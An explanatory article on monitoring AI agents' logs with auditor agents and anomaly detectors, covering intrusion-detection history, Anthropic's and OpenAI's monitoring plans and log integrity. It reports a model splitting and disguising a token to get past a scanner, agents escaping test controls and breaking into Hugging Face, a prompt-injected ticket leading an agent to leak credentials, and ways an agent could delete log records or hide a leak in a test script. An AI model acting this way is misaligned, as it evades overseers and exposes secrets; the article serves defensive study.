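# Automated security auditor agents and anomaly detection over the logs of AI agents

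## Agents, their logs and two ways of checking them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a shell, a browser or a database. Companies that run agents can keep a log of what the agents did, and several AI developers and software companies plan to use two kinds of software to search those logs for security problems. Auditor agents are AI agents that examine systems or logs and report what they find. Anomaly detectors are programs, usually statistical ones, that score how far activity departs from a learned pattern. Anomaly detection is much older than language models, as is most of the vocabulary used to describe both methods.

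*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, cites a Deloitte survey that gives some sense of the demand. In the survey, 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, while 21% reported a mature way of governing them. Stated intentions are weak evidence of what companies will do, but the gap between the two figures is large.

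### What an agent does and what the log keeps

The language model inside an agent only produces output, so it cannot open a file by itself. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, describe a call to a model as one that "generates a response or requests a tool call". To request a tool, the model supplies the tool's name and arguments. The program around the model runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next step. A tool call is one such request, together with its arguments and result. The companion document, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, gives the examples of looking up a customer's purchase history, emailing a colleague and completing a payment. An email or a payment changes something outside the model, so a record of tool calls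 matters for security as well as for finding bugs.

Take an invented maintenance agent at a software company. When somebody files a ticket, a written request to fix a fault, the agent reads it, edits a file, runs the tests and opens a change request, which a programmer then accepts or rejects. An ordinary run leaves four records. One night a run leaves six:

| Time | Tool call | Argument | Result |
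|---|---|---|---|
| 02:11:04 | Read ticket | Ticket 4127 | Text of the ticket |
| 02:11:31 | Edit file | Script for the sales report | Saved |
| 02:11:50 | Read file | Credentials file, with passwords and access keys | Contents of the file |
| 02:12:02 | Send web request | An address outside the company | Accepted |
| 02:12:20 | Run tests | All tests | All passed |
| 02:12:41 | Open change request | Fix for ticket 4127 | Opened |

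The agent audit log is a time-ordered record of what the company's agents did, kept for later examination. The six records form one trace, the part of the log that belongs to one run of one task.

The name comes from ordinary computer security. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities. It defines an *audit trail* more strictly, as a record sufficient to reconstruct the sequence of events around an operation, from its beginning to its result. The table above is an audit log but not an audit trail, because it doesn't show what the agent sent to the outside address.

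Real agent logs are messier than the table. Wang and colleagues call them semi-structured because times, model names and the links between steps sit in fixed fields, while questions, retrieved documents and the model's own messages are free text. OpenTelemetry proposes common names for the records, such as `invoke_agent` for starting an agent and `execute_tool` for a tool call, as well as fields for an agent's name, identifier and version. An April 2026 copy of the proposal still had the status "Development", so a company that adopts the format has to expect it to change.

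### A score and a verdict

The night run may be harmless. The tests may need a database password, and the outside address may be where the company downloads its software libraries. But the agent may instead have sent the company's passwords to a stranger.

An anomaly detector compares new activity with a baseline, a model of usual activity that it usually builds from earlier logs. It gives each event or trace an anomaly score, which is higher the less expected the activity is. The night run would probably score high, because in earlier runs the agent never opened the credentials file and never contacted an address outside the company. Someone still has to choose the score at which the detector raises a flag. Because the score measures how unexpected activity is rather than how harmful, it would be just as high on the first night after the company put its test database behind a new password,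 and it would be low if the agent had been leaking passwords every night while the detector was building its baseline.

An auditor agent gathers evidence and gives a reasoned verdict. Starting from the same trace, it could open the ticket to see whether the task required a password, look up who owns the outside address, search the network records for the size of the request, and check whether anyone had meant to give the maintenance agent access to that file. It might then report a "probable leak of the database password" and attach the supporting records. This claim of harm can be false, so the evidence has to be in a form that somebody else can check. An auditor agent can also start without a suspicious trace. For example, it can inspect permissions and find that every agent in the company has access to the credentials file, before any agent has opened it.

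Wang and colleagues divide the research in a similar way. Nine of their 90 studies are about detecting abnormal runs. Three use explicit signals, such as timing, the order of actions or the flow of data. The other six use language models to judge the fuller context, because some behaviour is abnormal only in relation to the task, the agent's expected conduct or a safety requirement. For example, opening a credentials file is routine in a run meant to replace an expired database password but alarming in a run about a sales report.

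The comparison with the two examiners is only approximate. One of the signal-based methods learns nothing from earlier runs and instead looks for repeated calls with similar content, to catch an agent stuck in a loop. A language model that reads one finished trace and returns a suspicion rating, usually called an LLM (large language model) monitor, fits neither kind, because it has no baseline of usual activity and looks nothing up. A good result for such a monitor is some evidence of how well an auditor agent can read a trace, but very little of how well it can investigate one.

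### Rules, guards and yearly audits

Companies already have simpler means of protection, and it is easy to credit one with the strengths of another.

A fixed rule might raise an alert whenever an agent opens the credentials file. Harang and Mell, in *Micro-Signatures*, describe intrusion detection as divided between this approach, which looks for patterns of known attacks, and anomaly detection, which learns a normal pattern and alerts on anything outside it. A fixed rule needs few resources, and anyone can see why it raised an alert. The credentials rule would have caught the night run, provided that somebody had thought of that file in advance. It would not have raised an alert if the agent had found the same password in an old backup folder.

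A guard sits between an agent's model and its tools, where it can act before harm occurs. It resembles an intrusion prevention system. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems*, a NIST bulletin (Radack, 2007), defines intrusion detection as monitoring the events in a system or network and analysing them for signs of possible incidents. An intrusion prevention system can do all of that and also try to stop the incident. These official definitions come from NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007). NIST published a draft revision in 2012 but retired it without finalising it. In the example, a guard would block the request to contact the outside address at 02:12:02. Wang and colleagues describe one such guard, Agent-Sentry, which intercepts a run before security-sensitive tool calls.

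The guard has to decide at once, knowing only what the agent has done so far, and a wrong refusal breaks a legitimate job. An examiner of stored logs sees the whole run and can take an hour over it, but by then the password is gone. Four of the nine detection methods in the review can produce their result while the agent is still running, but that saves the password only if a person or another program can halt the run in time.

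The auditor agent's method is closest to that of a yearly audit by people, who ask for evidence, compare it with a written standard and sign a report. Human auditors typically look at a sample, and months may pass after the night run before anyone reads its trace, if anyone does. An auditor agent would do the same sort of work every night or after every change.

The word "audit" is confusing. *A Model of Security Monitoring* (Bishop, 1989) distinguishes logging, which records information, from auditing, which analyses it. In that sense, anomaly detectors and auditor agents both audit. Both can also detect, meaning they signal that something may be wrong. Neither blocks anything unless someone connects it to a mechanism that can.

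### Origins in the audit trails of the 1980s

The idea of finding misuse through statistics on logs goes back at least to James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a report for an unnamed customer. The customer already kept audit trails of who used what and for how long, but these were a by-product of accounting and went mostly to the data-processing staff. Anderson assumed that such records describe the use of a computer well enough to establish "normal" ranges for the time of day, the length of a session, the volume of data and the files involved. The prototype ran once a day, compared each session with earlier sessions of the same kind, and reported any measure more than 2.58 standard deviations from the mean. Anderson puts that in "the five percent range", but for a normal distribution it is about one percent. The prototype would also report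 a session as a new event if it used a set of files not seen before.

Anderson then asked whom such a system would catch, and ranked three kinds of insider by how hard they are to find:

- The masquerader works under somebody else's name and password. This use comes on top of the real owner's, so it should disturb the owner's pattern.
- The legitimate user misuses access that he really has. Anderson did not expect the records of such a user to look abnormal, and thought that no statistical method would notice small abuses, such as printing Snoopy calendars.
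- The clandestine user has or seizes control of the machine itself and can switch off the recording. The trail then holds nothing to analyse.

Others soon built on the report. According to the timeline in *A Historical Perspective*, a textbook chapter on intrusion detection, the US Navy funded the research institute SRI in 1985 to build a first prototype of IDES, which combined statistical tests with rules. The timeline dates Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* to 1986, though later writers usually cite the 1987 journal version. Denning made explicit the central assumption that someone who exploits a system's weaknesses has to use the system abnormally, so abnormal patterns in the audit records can reveal security violations. This works only if misuse differs from ordinary use and the log records the difference. Anderson had already published a counterexample to each condition,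 the legitimate user for the first and the clandestine user for the second.

These early systems profiled people, whereas Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) profiled programs in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*. They recorded system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file. They built each program's baseline partly by running it in as many normal ways as possible and partly by tracing it in live use. Short sequences of calls distinguished normal from abnormal operation well for several common UNIX programs.

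### What changes when AI agents are on both sides

The maintenance agent gives some reason to doubt that agents are as regular as UNIX programs, even though a tool call looks much like a system call. The agent works whenever a ticket arrives, so a run at 02:11 is not unusual. Anderson had already pointed out that nobody can detect use outside normal hours if all hours are normal. The agent also edits different files for different tickets, so a test for sets of files not seen before would have reported the night run and nearly every other run too. In this respect the agent is more like a person with varied work than a program with a fixed job.

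The agent also acts under its own account, with access that the company gave it. It is therefore like Anderson's legitimate user, whose misuse he expected to be hard to see in the records. But the person behind the misuse may be an outsider who never logs in. In prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads, such as a ticket or a web page, so that the agent treats it as instructions. If someone added a last line to ticket 4127 with an instruction to send the credentials file to an outside address, the maintenance agent might do it, because the model receives that line as text along with the genuine request. This is something like a masquerade, since the outsider acts through the agent's account, but it doesn't require a stolen password.

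An examiner of agents has one advantage over the security officers of 1980, whose accounting records showed how much data moved but rarely why. An agent's log may contain the ticket, the arguments of each call and sometimes the model's stated reasons, so the examiner can compare what the agent did with what the task required. The examiner can do this without settling what the agent "intended". Radack's bulletin counts policy violations as incidents whether or not they are malicious, and gives the example of a user who mistypes an address and tries to connect to the wrong system.

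A security team can't read thousands of traces to make that comparison, so the second change is to use an AI agent as the examiner. Wetmore (1993), in *Paradigms for the Reduction of Audit Trails*, noted that the makers of intrusion-detection packages expected security officers to inspect the logs carefully as well as use the package's output. In practice, most administrators relied on the package's conclusions alone. An auditor agent could do the careful inspection, but administrators could equally rely on its better-written conclusions without checking the logs themselves.

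*LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviews 145 papers that apply language models to the logs of ordinary software. According to the review, language models can handle unfamiliar wording and consider a log together with tickets, code and configuration, which older methods based on fixed templates do badly. However, they can take in only a limited amount of text at once, add delay and cost, and can expose private data. They can also hallucinate, making statements that the evidence doesn't support, which can mislead the people who respond to an incident.

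An auditor agent could also be misled by the text it reads. To judge the night run, it has to read ticket 4127, which still contains the line that misled the maintenance agent. An anomaly detector that only counts tool calls and compares their order doesn't take instructions from a ticket, but an attacker who knows its baseline can try to keep the agent's tool calls within it.

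## What has been planned and the reasoning behind it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, plans to have AI examine the records of its own AI development by January 1, 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). This is a goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, already uses AI agents to investigate the activity of its other agents, and it expanded that system considerably after an incident in July 2026. The two companies differ in whom they monitor and how far they have progressed, but their plans depend on the same argument, which has six premises.

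### Anthropic's Roadmap

Anthropic's goal that bears most directly on agent logs is called "eyes on everything". The company wants "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities", with AI analysing them for security threats and concerning behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. It also wants to prevent theft or sabotage of its models, check that they follow the constitution it has written for Claude, and make sure that no insider, attacker or AI model has manipulated the training.

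The records would therefore have to show what employees do as well as what an agent audit log covers. Combining them matters because some harm is visible only across several records. For example, an employee might give an agent new access on Monday, and the agent might use it to copy a model on Thursday, but neither record would look odd on its own.

Anthropic has set the same date for "fully automated attack investigations", which concern the users of its products rather than insiders. The company has already seen coordinated efforts to use its systems for espionage. It argues that blocking single answers isn't enough to stop them, because an investigator may have to find patterns across many users and conversations. It believes it can build an auditor agent that does this with little or no human involvement, which would leave hardly anyone to check the agent's verdicts. The agent would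 begin with possible cyber attacks and only some of Anthropic's products.

A wider security goal is to complete, by July 1, 2027, a "strong majority" of a list of improvements that protect the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the training process. In October 2026 the company added goals for the security of its computing platform and the physical security of data centres. Much of this work has little to do with examining logs, but an auditor agent is of little use if an intruder controls the machine it runs on.

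It's debatable how firm these goals are. Anthropic reserves the right to revise the Roadmap, though it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't carry it out. The January goal is only to be "moving toward" the eyes-on-everything state. The company expects to have achieved most of its goals, including that state, by the time AI can automate the work of large research teams, which it considers plausible as soon as early 2027. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing the risks of its models, has a section on the Roadmap. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a review of an earlier version by the blogger thezvi, calls the framework "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and objects that none of the safeguards planned for automated research deals with its main danger, a very rapid gain in capability. A complete record wouldn't prevent such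 a gain, though it might help people notice one.

The May 5 version of Anthropic (2026) gives all three goals the same dates and wording as the October version. The revision log, which runs to October 19, has no entry about progress on either January goal, so outsiders can't tell how close those goals are to being met.

The company's record on its other goals is mixed. It finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards almost three months early, and by Anthropic's account the system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. That is a good sign for its ability to automate security work, but an investigator who finds no leak in a log may have missed one, and doesn't get the immediate feedback that an attacker gets when trying to pass a filter. The company also postponed part of a secure research project from May to September, and it retired a goal on Claude's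 constitution and a routine check of training data that had turned up nothing new.

Anomaly detection has a weaker place in these plans. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of completed and replaced goals, lists the candidates the company was considering in February 2026 for its "moonshot" security research. One was to try to build behavioural models that flag anomalous activity by users and services and adapt as ways of working change. Such a detector would soon stop flagging a harmless change in routine, but it might also stop flagging a leak that recurred every night.

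Another candidate was an initial assessment of which AI security tools are feasible today, including tools for anomaly detection. Anthropic intended to begin one to three projects, and by April 2 it had begun two others. One was a small prototype of its main work under extreme security practices. The other was a way to prove which model weights produced a given output, and as part of that project Anthropic began signing its internal token traffic, the stream of text fragments that its models process. Anthropic chose neither of the candidates that mentioned anomaly detection, though it could still use anomaly detection to analyse its central records.

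### OpenAI's monitoring system

*Security on the Path to AGI* (March 2025) is an early statement of OpenAI's plans. The company already had AI-driven security agents that supplemented its ordinary methods of detecting attacks. It was also building a "unified pipeline" to see and control the actions of its agent products in real time.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a clearer reason to examine whole runs. It describes a task in which a model designed to work alone for very long periods tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and joined them only when the program ran, so the full string did not appear in one place until then. Each step could look acceptable by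 itself, so a reviewer would need to see the whole sequence to recognize what the model was doing.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole run, can pause it and alerts the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. One of them was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which did no damage only because it timed out. The replay is modest evidence, since the set was small and OpenAI rated the severity of the misses itself.

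OpenAI's monitoring still had gaps in July 2026, when agents in one of its cybersecurity tests got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had no monitors for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what the developer intends) active in those tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which followed in August, requires monitoring for all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which a model at least as capable as Sol, one of the company's recent models, uses tools.

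OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), from October, divides the system into four automatic layers, with people at the end. Diario TI and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explain what each layer does:

- Activation probes are small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, even at the price of false alarms. It also passes on a random 5% of the activity they don't flag, because it is still finding out whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
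- A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls.
- An investigative agent takes up what the reviewer flags. It can read the agent's whole history, check what an evaluation was for, and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence.
- For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other records before it decides whether to alert a person.

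The reviewer is an LLM monitor, and the two layers after it are auditor agents. None of the four layers compares activity with a baseline, as an anomaly detector would. The probes act as a filter that takes little compute, but they look for signs of trouble inside the model rather than for unusual actions in its logs. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't use such probes, because it has no access to the model's internal activity. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI sends activity from its most advanced training runs and from internal use of Codex, its coding agent, straight to the reviewer without using the probes.

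*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 18, 2026), the latest account of coverage, reports that the company was monitoring its most advanced models in most internal and external deployment settings, including every internal setting that uses tools. OpenAI had also begun to use agents for inspection. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes how the company had its strongest models attack the boundaries of the training environment to find weaknesses.

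OpenAI would like monitoring to become part of the case for continuing to train a model. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, the company argues for compulsory safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, as in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the suggested contents:

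- storage of agent transcripts that nobody can alter
- live monitoring that misses few misaligned actions
- alerts that call a person and automatically pause the run

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so they are a goal and not yet its practice.

### Other companies, and the state of each plan

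Other developers' statements are less directly about logs. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) lists readiness, proactive risk assessment and collaboration as Google DeepMind's priorities, which are too general to count as a plan for examining what agents do. Nvidia announced an open-source platform in September 2026, but The Indian Express describes its purpose as keeping agents inside their sandboxes (isolated environments), which is closer to containment than to auditing. Google and Datadog have designed agents that investigate flagged activity for other companies' security teams.

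| Who | What | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Central records of critical AI development, with analysis by AI | Target: January 1, 2027 | Planned |
| Anthropic | Automated attack investigations, first for cyber attacks and some products | Target: January 1, 2027 | Planned |
| Anthropic | Wider hardening of internal systems | Target: July 1, 2027 | Under way |
| Anthropic | Adaptive models that flag anomalous activity; assessment of AI security tools | February 2026 | Candidates, not among the projects begun in April |
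| OpenAI | Security agents that help to detect attacks | March 2025 | In internal use |
| OpenAI | Unified pipeline for seeing and controlling agent actions | March 2025 | In development at that date |
| OpenAI | Monitor of whole runs by a long-running model | July 2026 | In pilot, with limited internal use |
| OpenAI | Layered monitoring with investigative agents | August to November 2026 | In use, in most deployment settings |
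| OpenAI | Safety cases for training | September 2026 | Proposed guidelines |
| OpenAI | Models that attack the boundaries of the training environment | October 2026 | In internal use |

Each row describes something that the developer does, or would do, for itself, and each status comes from the developer's own account.

### The argument in six premises

Anthropic and OpenAI don't set out their reasoning in numbered steps. But they expect the examination of records to reduce harm, and that conclusion needs six premises:

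1. The log contains the relevant actions.
2. The record is true.
3. Harm leaves a mark in the record.
4. An examiner can find the mark at a bearable number of false alarms.
5. The auditor agent reports reliably.
6. The finding comes early enough for someone to act on it.

The plan works only if all six premises hold, so small weaknesses compound. If, for illustration, each premise held in 90% of the harmful cases in which all the earlier ones held, the plan would work in 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of harmful cases. An attacker needs to make only one premise fail and can choose the weakest. A plan that fails about half the time may still be worth having, because a dishonest employee might not risk a 50% chance of discovery, but it is much less clear that the same risk would deter an AI agent.

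Even a perfect examiner can't find an action that was never logged. Anthropic faces this problem with its own customers. It offers many of them "zero data retention" so that they can be confident their sensitive information is safe, and it has said that offering this to everyone would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse. It finished an internal report on the question in March 2026. In May it decided against a new public goal and said it was undertaking a major project to improve data retention for certain future models. The examiner also has to receive the log. OpenAI had recorded enough activity from the July incident to replay it later, but no misalignment monitor was running on that activity at the time.

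A false log can do more damage than a missing one, because it leads the auditor to clear the agent. Suppose the maintenance agent could delete two of its six records, the one for opening the credentials file and the one for contacting the outside address. The remaining four would look just like an ordinary run. The Indian Express gives write-once storage as an example of how OpenAI would protect transcripts. This would stop the agent from deleting records after they were written, but it wouldn't help if the agent controlled the program that wrote them.

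Even a true and complete log is useless for detecting harmful runs if they look the same in it as harmless ones. Detection therefore rests on the premise that they look different, an early form of which was Denning's assumption that misuse is abnormal. In the case of the divided token, the signs of misuse were in the sequence of steps and in the model's reasoning, where it wrote openly that it was getting round the scanner. OpenAI acknowledges that monitoring depends on this sort of openness, and regards a model that writes down its intention to cheat as more "monitorable" than one that leaves it out. Suppose an agent leaked a password that its task required, through an address that the task also required, and its stated reasons mentioned only the task. The log might then contain nothing to distinguish the leak from ordinary work.

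The premise about false alarms is necessary because a detector that flagged every run would catch every leak, but nobody would use it. How many false alarms a company can tolerate depends on how much disruption each one causes. At OpenAI, a highest-priority alert calls in the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so a false alarm can stop an expensive training run. Monitoring also takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely by type of work.

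An auditor agent might hallucinate a leak, obey a line in a ticket, or open the right trace and still dismiss the leak it contains. Its reliability matters more as fewer people check its work. Anthropic wants to investigate attacks with hardly any people, and OpenAI expects that models will soon "drive most security work, including defending against other models". If an auditor agent wrongly accuses someone, a person who receives the report can check the evidence, but a wrongly cleared run produces no report, so the error stays hidden unless the company re-examines a sample of cleared runs.

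A correct report can also come too late. In the night run, the request to the outside address came 12 seconds after the credentials file was opened, but a report within the hour might still have let the company change the password before anyone used it. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity, though detection may come some time after the activity itself. The teams then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. According to NDTV Profit, the company is also moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for its most advanced training runs and for internal use of Codex. If it met all three targets, up to 90 minutes could pass between an action and a pause.

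OpenAI's replay of the July incident suggests that its current monitors would have caught the agents in time. Diario TI reports that in the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has published a validation of this result. OpenAI had also expanded the monitors in response to this incident, so success on it is weak evidence about the next one. A case from September is better evidence because it happened in live use. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Because the model was already online, the alert could only limit what it did there.

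## What an agent's log contains and whether it can be trusted

The first two premises are that the log contains the relevant actions and that its records are true. An action may be missing, somebody may have changed a record afterwards, or a record may have been false from the start. Each of these failures needs its own remedy. Secure storage, for example, protects records from later changes but can't supply an action that never reached the log. Wang and colleagues point out that later analysis can't faithfully recover evidence that the logging software left out during the run.

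### Where and how recording happens

Wang and colleagues compare logging methods by where they record, what they record and how they capture it.

A logging method can record whole runs, individual calls to a model or tool, or communication such as messages between agents. A run-level record ties events together as parts of one job. Some methods cover several levels because each leaves a gap on its own. With call records alone, access to the credentials file and the web request in the night run would be unconnected events that might have come from different jobs. A run-level record might include the start of work on ticket 4127 and the final change request but omit the arguments of the calls in between.

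Handovers between agents are harder to trace. Suppose the maintenance agent can't contact outside addresses, so it asks a second agent to send the file. The first agent's log contains the message, and the second's contains the web request. Unless the two records share an identifier, an examiner can't establish that the message led to the request, even if each log is complete. Wang and colleagues found that existing methods commonly record local calls but preserve these connections inconsistently. One method they reviewed sends delegated calls through a shared gateway so that it can link each action to the delegation behind it.

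The review lists five kinds of information that a log may hold:

- context, such as which agent was acting, in what state and in which workflow
- the inputs and results of each operation
- measurements, such as times, cost and the amount of text processed
- reasoning, if the agent states a plan or an explanation
- permissions, meaning what the agent was allowed to do

Logs commonly include context, inputs, results and measurements, because software can often observe these directly. Fewer methods record reasoning, which the model has to state, or permissions, which have to be linked to each action. Missing permission records matter for security. If the night run's log doesn't show whether the maintenance agent was allowed to open the credentials file, an auditor agent that looks up the maintenance agent's permissions later will find only the current ones, which may be different.

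Most methods capture all this inside the agent's own software, for example with a wrapper, which is code placed around a function to record each use of it. A wrapper has access to the ticket, the agent's identity and the current step. A smaller group of methods records at a boundary, such as a gateway in front of the tools or the interface to the operating system. AgentSight, for example, places small probes in the core of the operating system and in the software that encrypts network traffic. A boundary recorder can catch activity from programs that nobody set up for logging. But it typically records only that some process opened a file, without linking it to ticket 4127, so an examiner has to match the process to the agent. Only a few methods in the review combine the two approaches.

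### What a standard record contains

OpenTelemetry calls the record of one operation a span. For a tool call, the only field that its proposal for agent records always requires is the name of the operation, `execute_tool`. If the call fails, the span must also give the kind of error. OpenTelemetry recommends including the tool's name, but the call's arguments and results, the agent's instructions, and the model's input and output messages are all "opt-in", so they are absent unless somebody switches them on.

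These defaults would keep very little of the night run. The table compares them with two fuller records and adds a variation in which the agent writes both suspicious steps into a test script and then runs the tests.

| Event | Default fields, with the tool's name | Arguments and results switched on | Recorder in the operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the credentials file | A "read file" call at 02:11:50 | The file's path and its contents | A process opened that file |
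| The agent contacts the outside address | A "send web request" call at 02:12:02 | The address, the data sent and the reply | A process connected to that address |
| A test script does both | A "run tests" call | "All passed", and the script's text in the earlier "edit file" call | The test program opened the file and connected to the address |

An examiner with only the default fields couldn't tell the credentials file from any other file. OpenTelemetry limits the default fields because messages and instructions are often large and sensitive, storage is expensive, regulations may apply, and a company may want different people to have access to operational data and to users' data. In the night run, recording the result at 02:11:50 would copy the company's passwords into the log, where anyone with access to the log could read them.

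OpenTelemetry suggests recording contents directly in the span mainly for uses such as pre-release testing. For live systems with sensitive data or a large volume of records, it recommends storing the contents separately, under their own access rules, and keeping only a reference in the span. An auditor agent would then need access to both stores, which would make its account attractive to an attacker.

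Some products can't work with the defaults. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service, available by application, that requires customers to capture the contents of prompts and responses. The service lists an agent for monitoring only if it meets this and several other technical conditions. A company that relied on the list could overlook the agents with the least detailed logs.

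The format is still provisional. According to Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the project moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by August 21.

AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, propose a fuller record, built partly on OpenTelemetry. Their software sorts events into three "surfaces":

- The operational surface covers calls to the agent's methods, the functions that make up its program, with their arguments, results and durations.
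- The cognitive surface covers prompts, the model's answers and any reasoning that the model exposes.
- The contextual surface covers exchanges with outside systems, such as web requests, database queries and file operations.

Each record has an identifier, a precise timestamp, the name of its surface, and the identifiers of its trace and span. These shared fields let an examiner link a stated plan to a method call and the call's outside effect. In the night run, the cognitive surface might contain the remark that the tests need a password, the operational surface might contain the call that read the file, and the contextual surface might contain the request to the outside address.

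AgentTrace produces its logs without changes to the agent's code. When the agent starts, AgentTrace replaces each selected method with a wrapper. The wrapper writes a "start" record, runs the original method, and then writes a "complete" record, or an "error" record if the method failed. AgentTrace also modifies common Python libraries for web requests and databases while the agent is running, so that each use produces a record.

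AgentTrace's design has gaps that matter more for security than for finding bugs. The operational records contain summaries of arguments and results, so they may omit a decisive detail. AgentTrace extracts reasoning only if the model's output marks it off from the answer. A logging failure never stops the agent. If the software can't send records to the remote store, it writes them to a local file. This helps keep the service running, but it also lets the agent go on acting while nobody outside its machine receives its log. AlSayyad and colleagues claim low overhead but report no measurements of the design's speed or of what it misses.

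### Actions that never reach the log

The test script is a hard case for log completeness. The maintenance agent edits a file, runs the tests and opens a change request, as on any other night. The log records these calls accurately, but the leak happens inside the test program, which appears in the log only as one call with the result "All passed".

AgentTrace might miss it too, because it modifies libraries inside the agent's own program, and tests usually run as a separate process. If the log includes arguments, the record of the edit contains the text of the script, and a careful examiner could find the offending lines there. But if the script downloaded its instructions when it ran, the log would not contain them. A recorder in the operating system would catch both the file access and the connection if it covered the machine that ran the tests.

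A log can therefore be complete only if somebody knows every route by which the agent can act. OpenTelemetry asks developers to add recording by hand for tool calls that automatic recording doesn't cover, and a developer can easily forget one. The proposal also allows sampling, in which the logging software keeps only some of the records to save space. A company that kept one run in ten at random would have a 90% chance of holding no record of the night run, so although sampling is a reasonable way to measure average delay, it's a poor way to look for a rare leak.

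A log can also record an action with too little detail to be useful. Some of the logs used in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) identified clicks on a web page by the element's number rather than the button's text, so the paper's rules for selecting suspicious actions couldn't distinguish a click on "Cancel" from a click on "Delete".

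Comparing an agent's log with an independent record can help show whether the log is complete. For example, each outgoing connection recorded by the company's firewall should match a web request in some agent's log or have another known cause. A connection with neither suggests a gap in the logs. OpenAI's automated investigations for sensitive work already compare transcripts with network logs, but they do so to judge suspicious runs, not to measure how complete the log is. The comparison can't reveal an action missing from both records, or a leak through a connection that the task needed anyway.

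### Records that someone changes later

Now suppose the log did contain the request to the outside address, and an intruder edits the record the next morning so that it names the company's own library server. The log is still complete in the sense that it has the right number of records, but it has lost its integrity.

A hash chain makes such an edit detectable. A hash function, H, turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length. A good one makes it practically impossible to find a second text with the same value. The chain begins with an agreed starting value, h(0), and each new value depends on the record and on the value before it:

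h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

For three records this gives h(1) = H(h(0), record 1), h(2) = H(h(1), record 2) and h(3) = H(h(2), record 3). The four-character values below are invented. Real ones are much longer, because four hexadecimal characters allow only 65,536 values and an intruder could try altered texts until one matched.

| Record | Original value | Value after the edit, if the intruder recalculates |
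|---|---|---|
| 1. Read credentials file | h(1) = 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. Send web request (the intruder changes the address) | h(2) = a94b | 3f08 |
| 3. Run tests | h(3) = 52d0 | e617 |

If the intruder changes only the text of record 2, a checker who recalculates the chain gets 3f08 where the log has a94b, which reveals a problem at that point. A more careful intruder also replaces h(2) and h(3) with the recalculated values. The altered chain is then consistent, so the checker can't detect the edit from the log alone. But if another machine, beyond the intruder's reach, holds the original newest value, 52d0, the checker will see that it doesn't match the altered log's e617. The same comparison exposes a deleted record, including the last one. Without the outside copy, a log that stopped after record 2 would look intact.

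If the company copies the newest hash every hour, an intruder who acts at 02:30 can rewrite everything logged since the 02:00 copy, and the 03:00 copy will match the false version. A mismatch doesn't restore the original text, so the company needs a second copy of the records as well as the hash.

The hash chain cannot detect that the software failed to record an event. In the test-script case, H would run over a few ordinary records and the result would pass every check. The chain also cannot detect the error if the logging program wrongly records the library server's address from the start, because the hash is then computed over the false text.

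An alternative is to keep the log where the agent can't alter it. Zhang and colleagues store records in an isolated environment where agents can add new events but can't read or change old ones. AgentTrace also calls its files append-only, but this describes only how its own code writes them, and another program with write permission could still edit the local file. Zhang and colleagues assume that attackers can't delete or modify recorded events or falsify where they came from, and they leave tampering out of scope. That is a fair way to isolate one research question, but a company that relies on their detection results has to make sure the assumption holds for its own logs.

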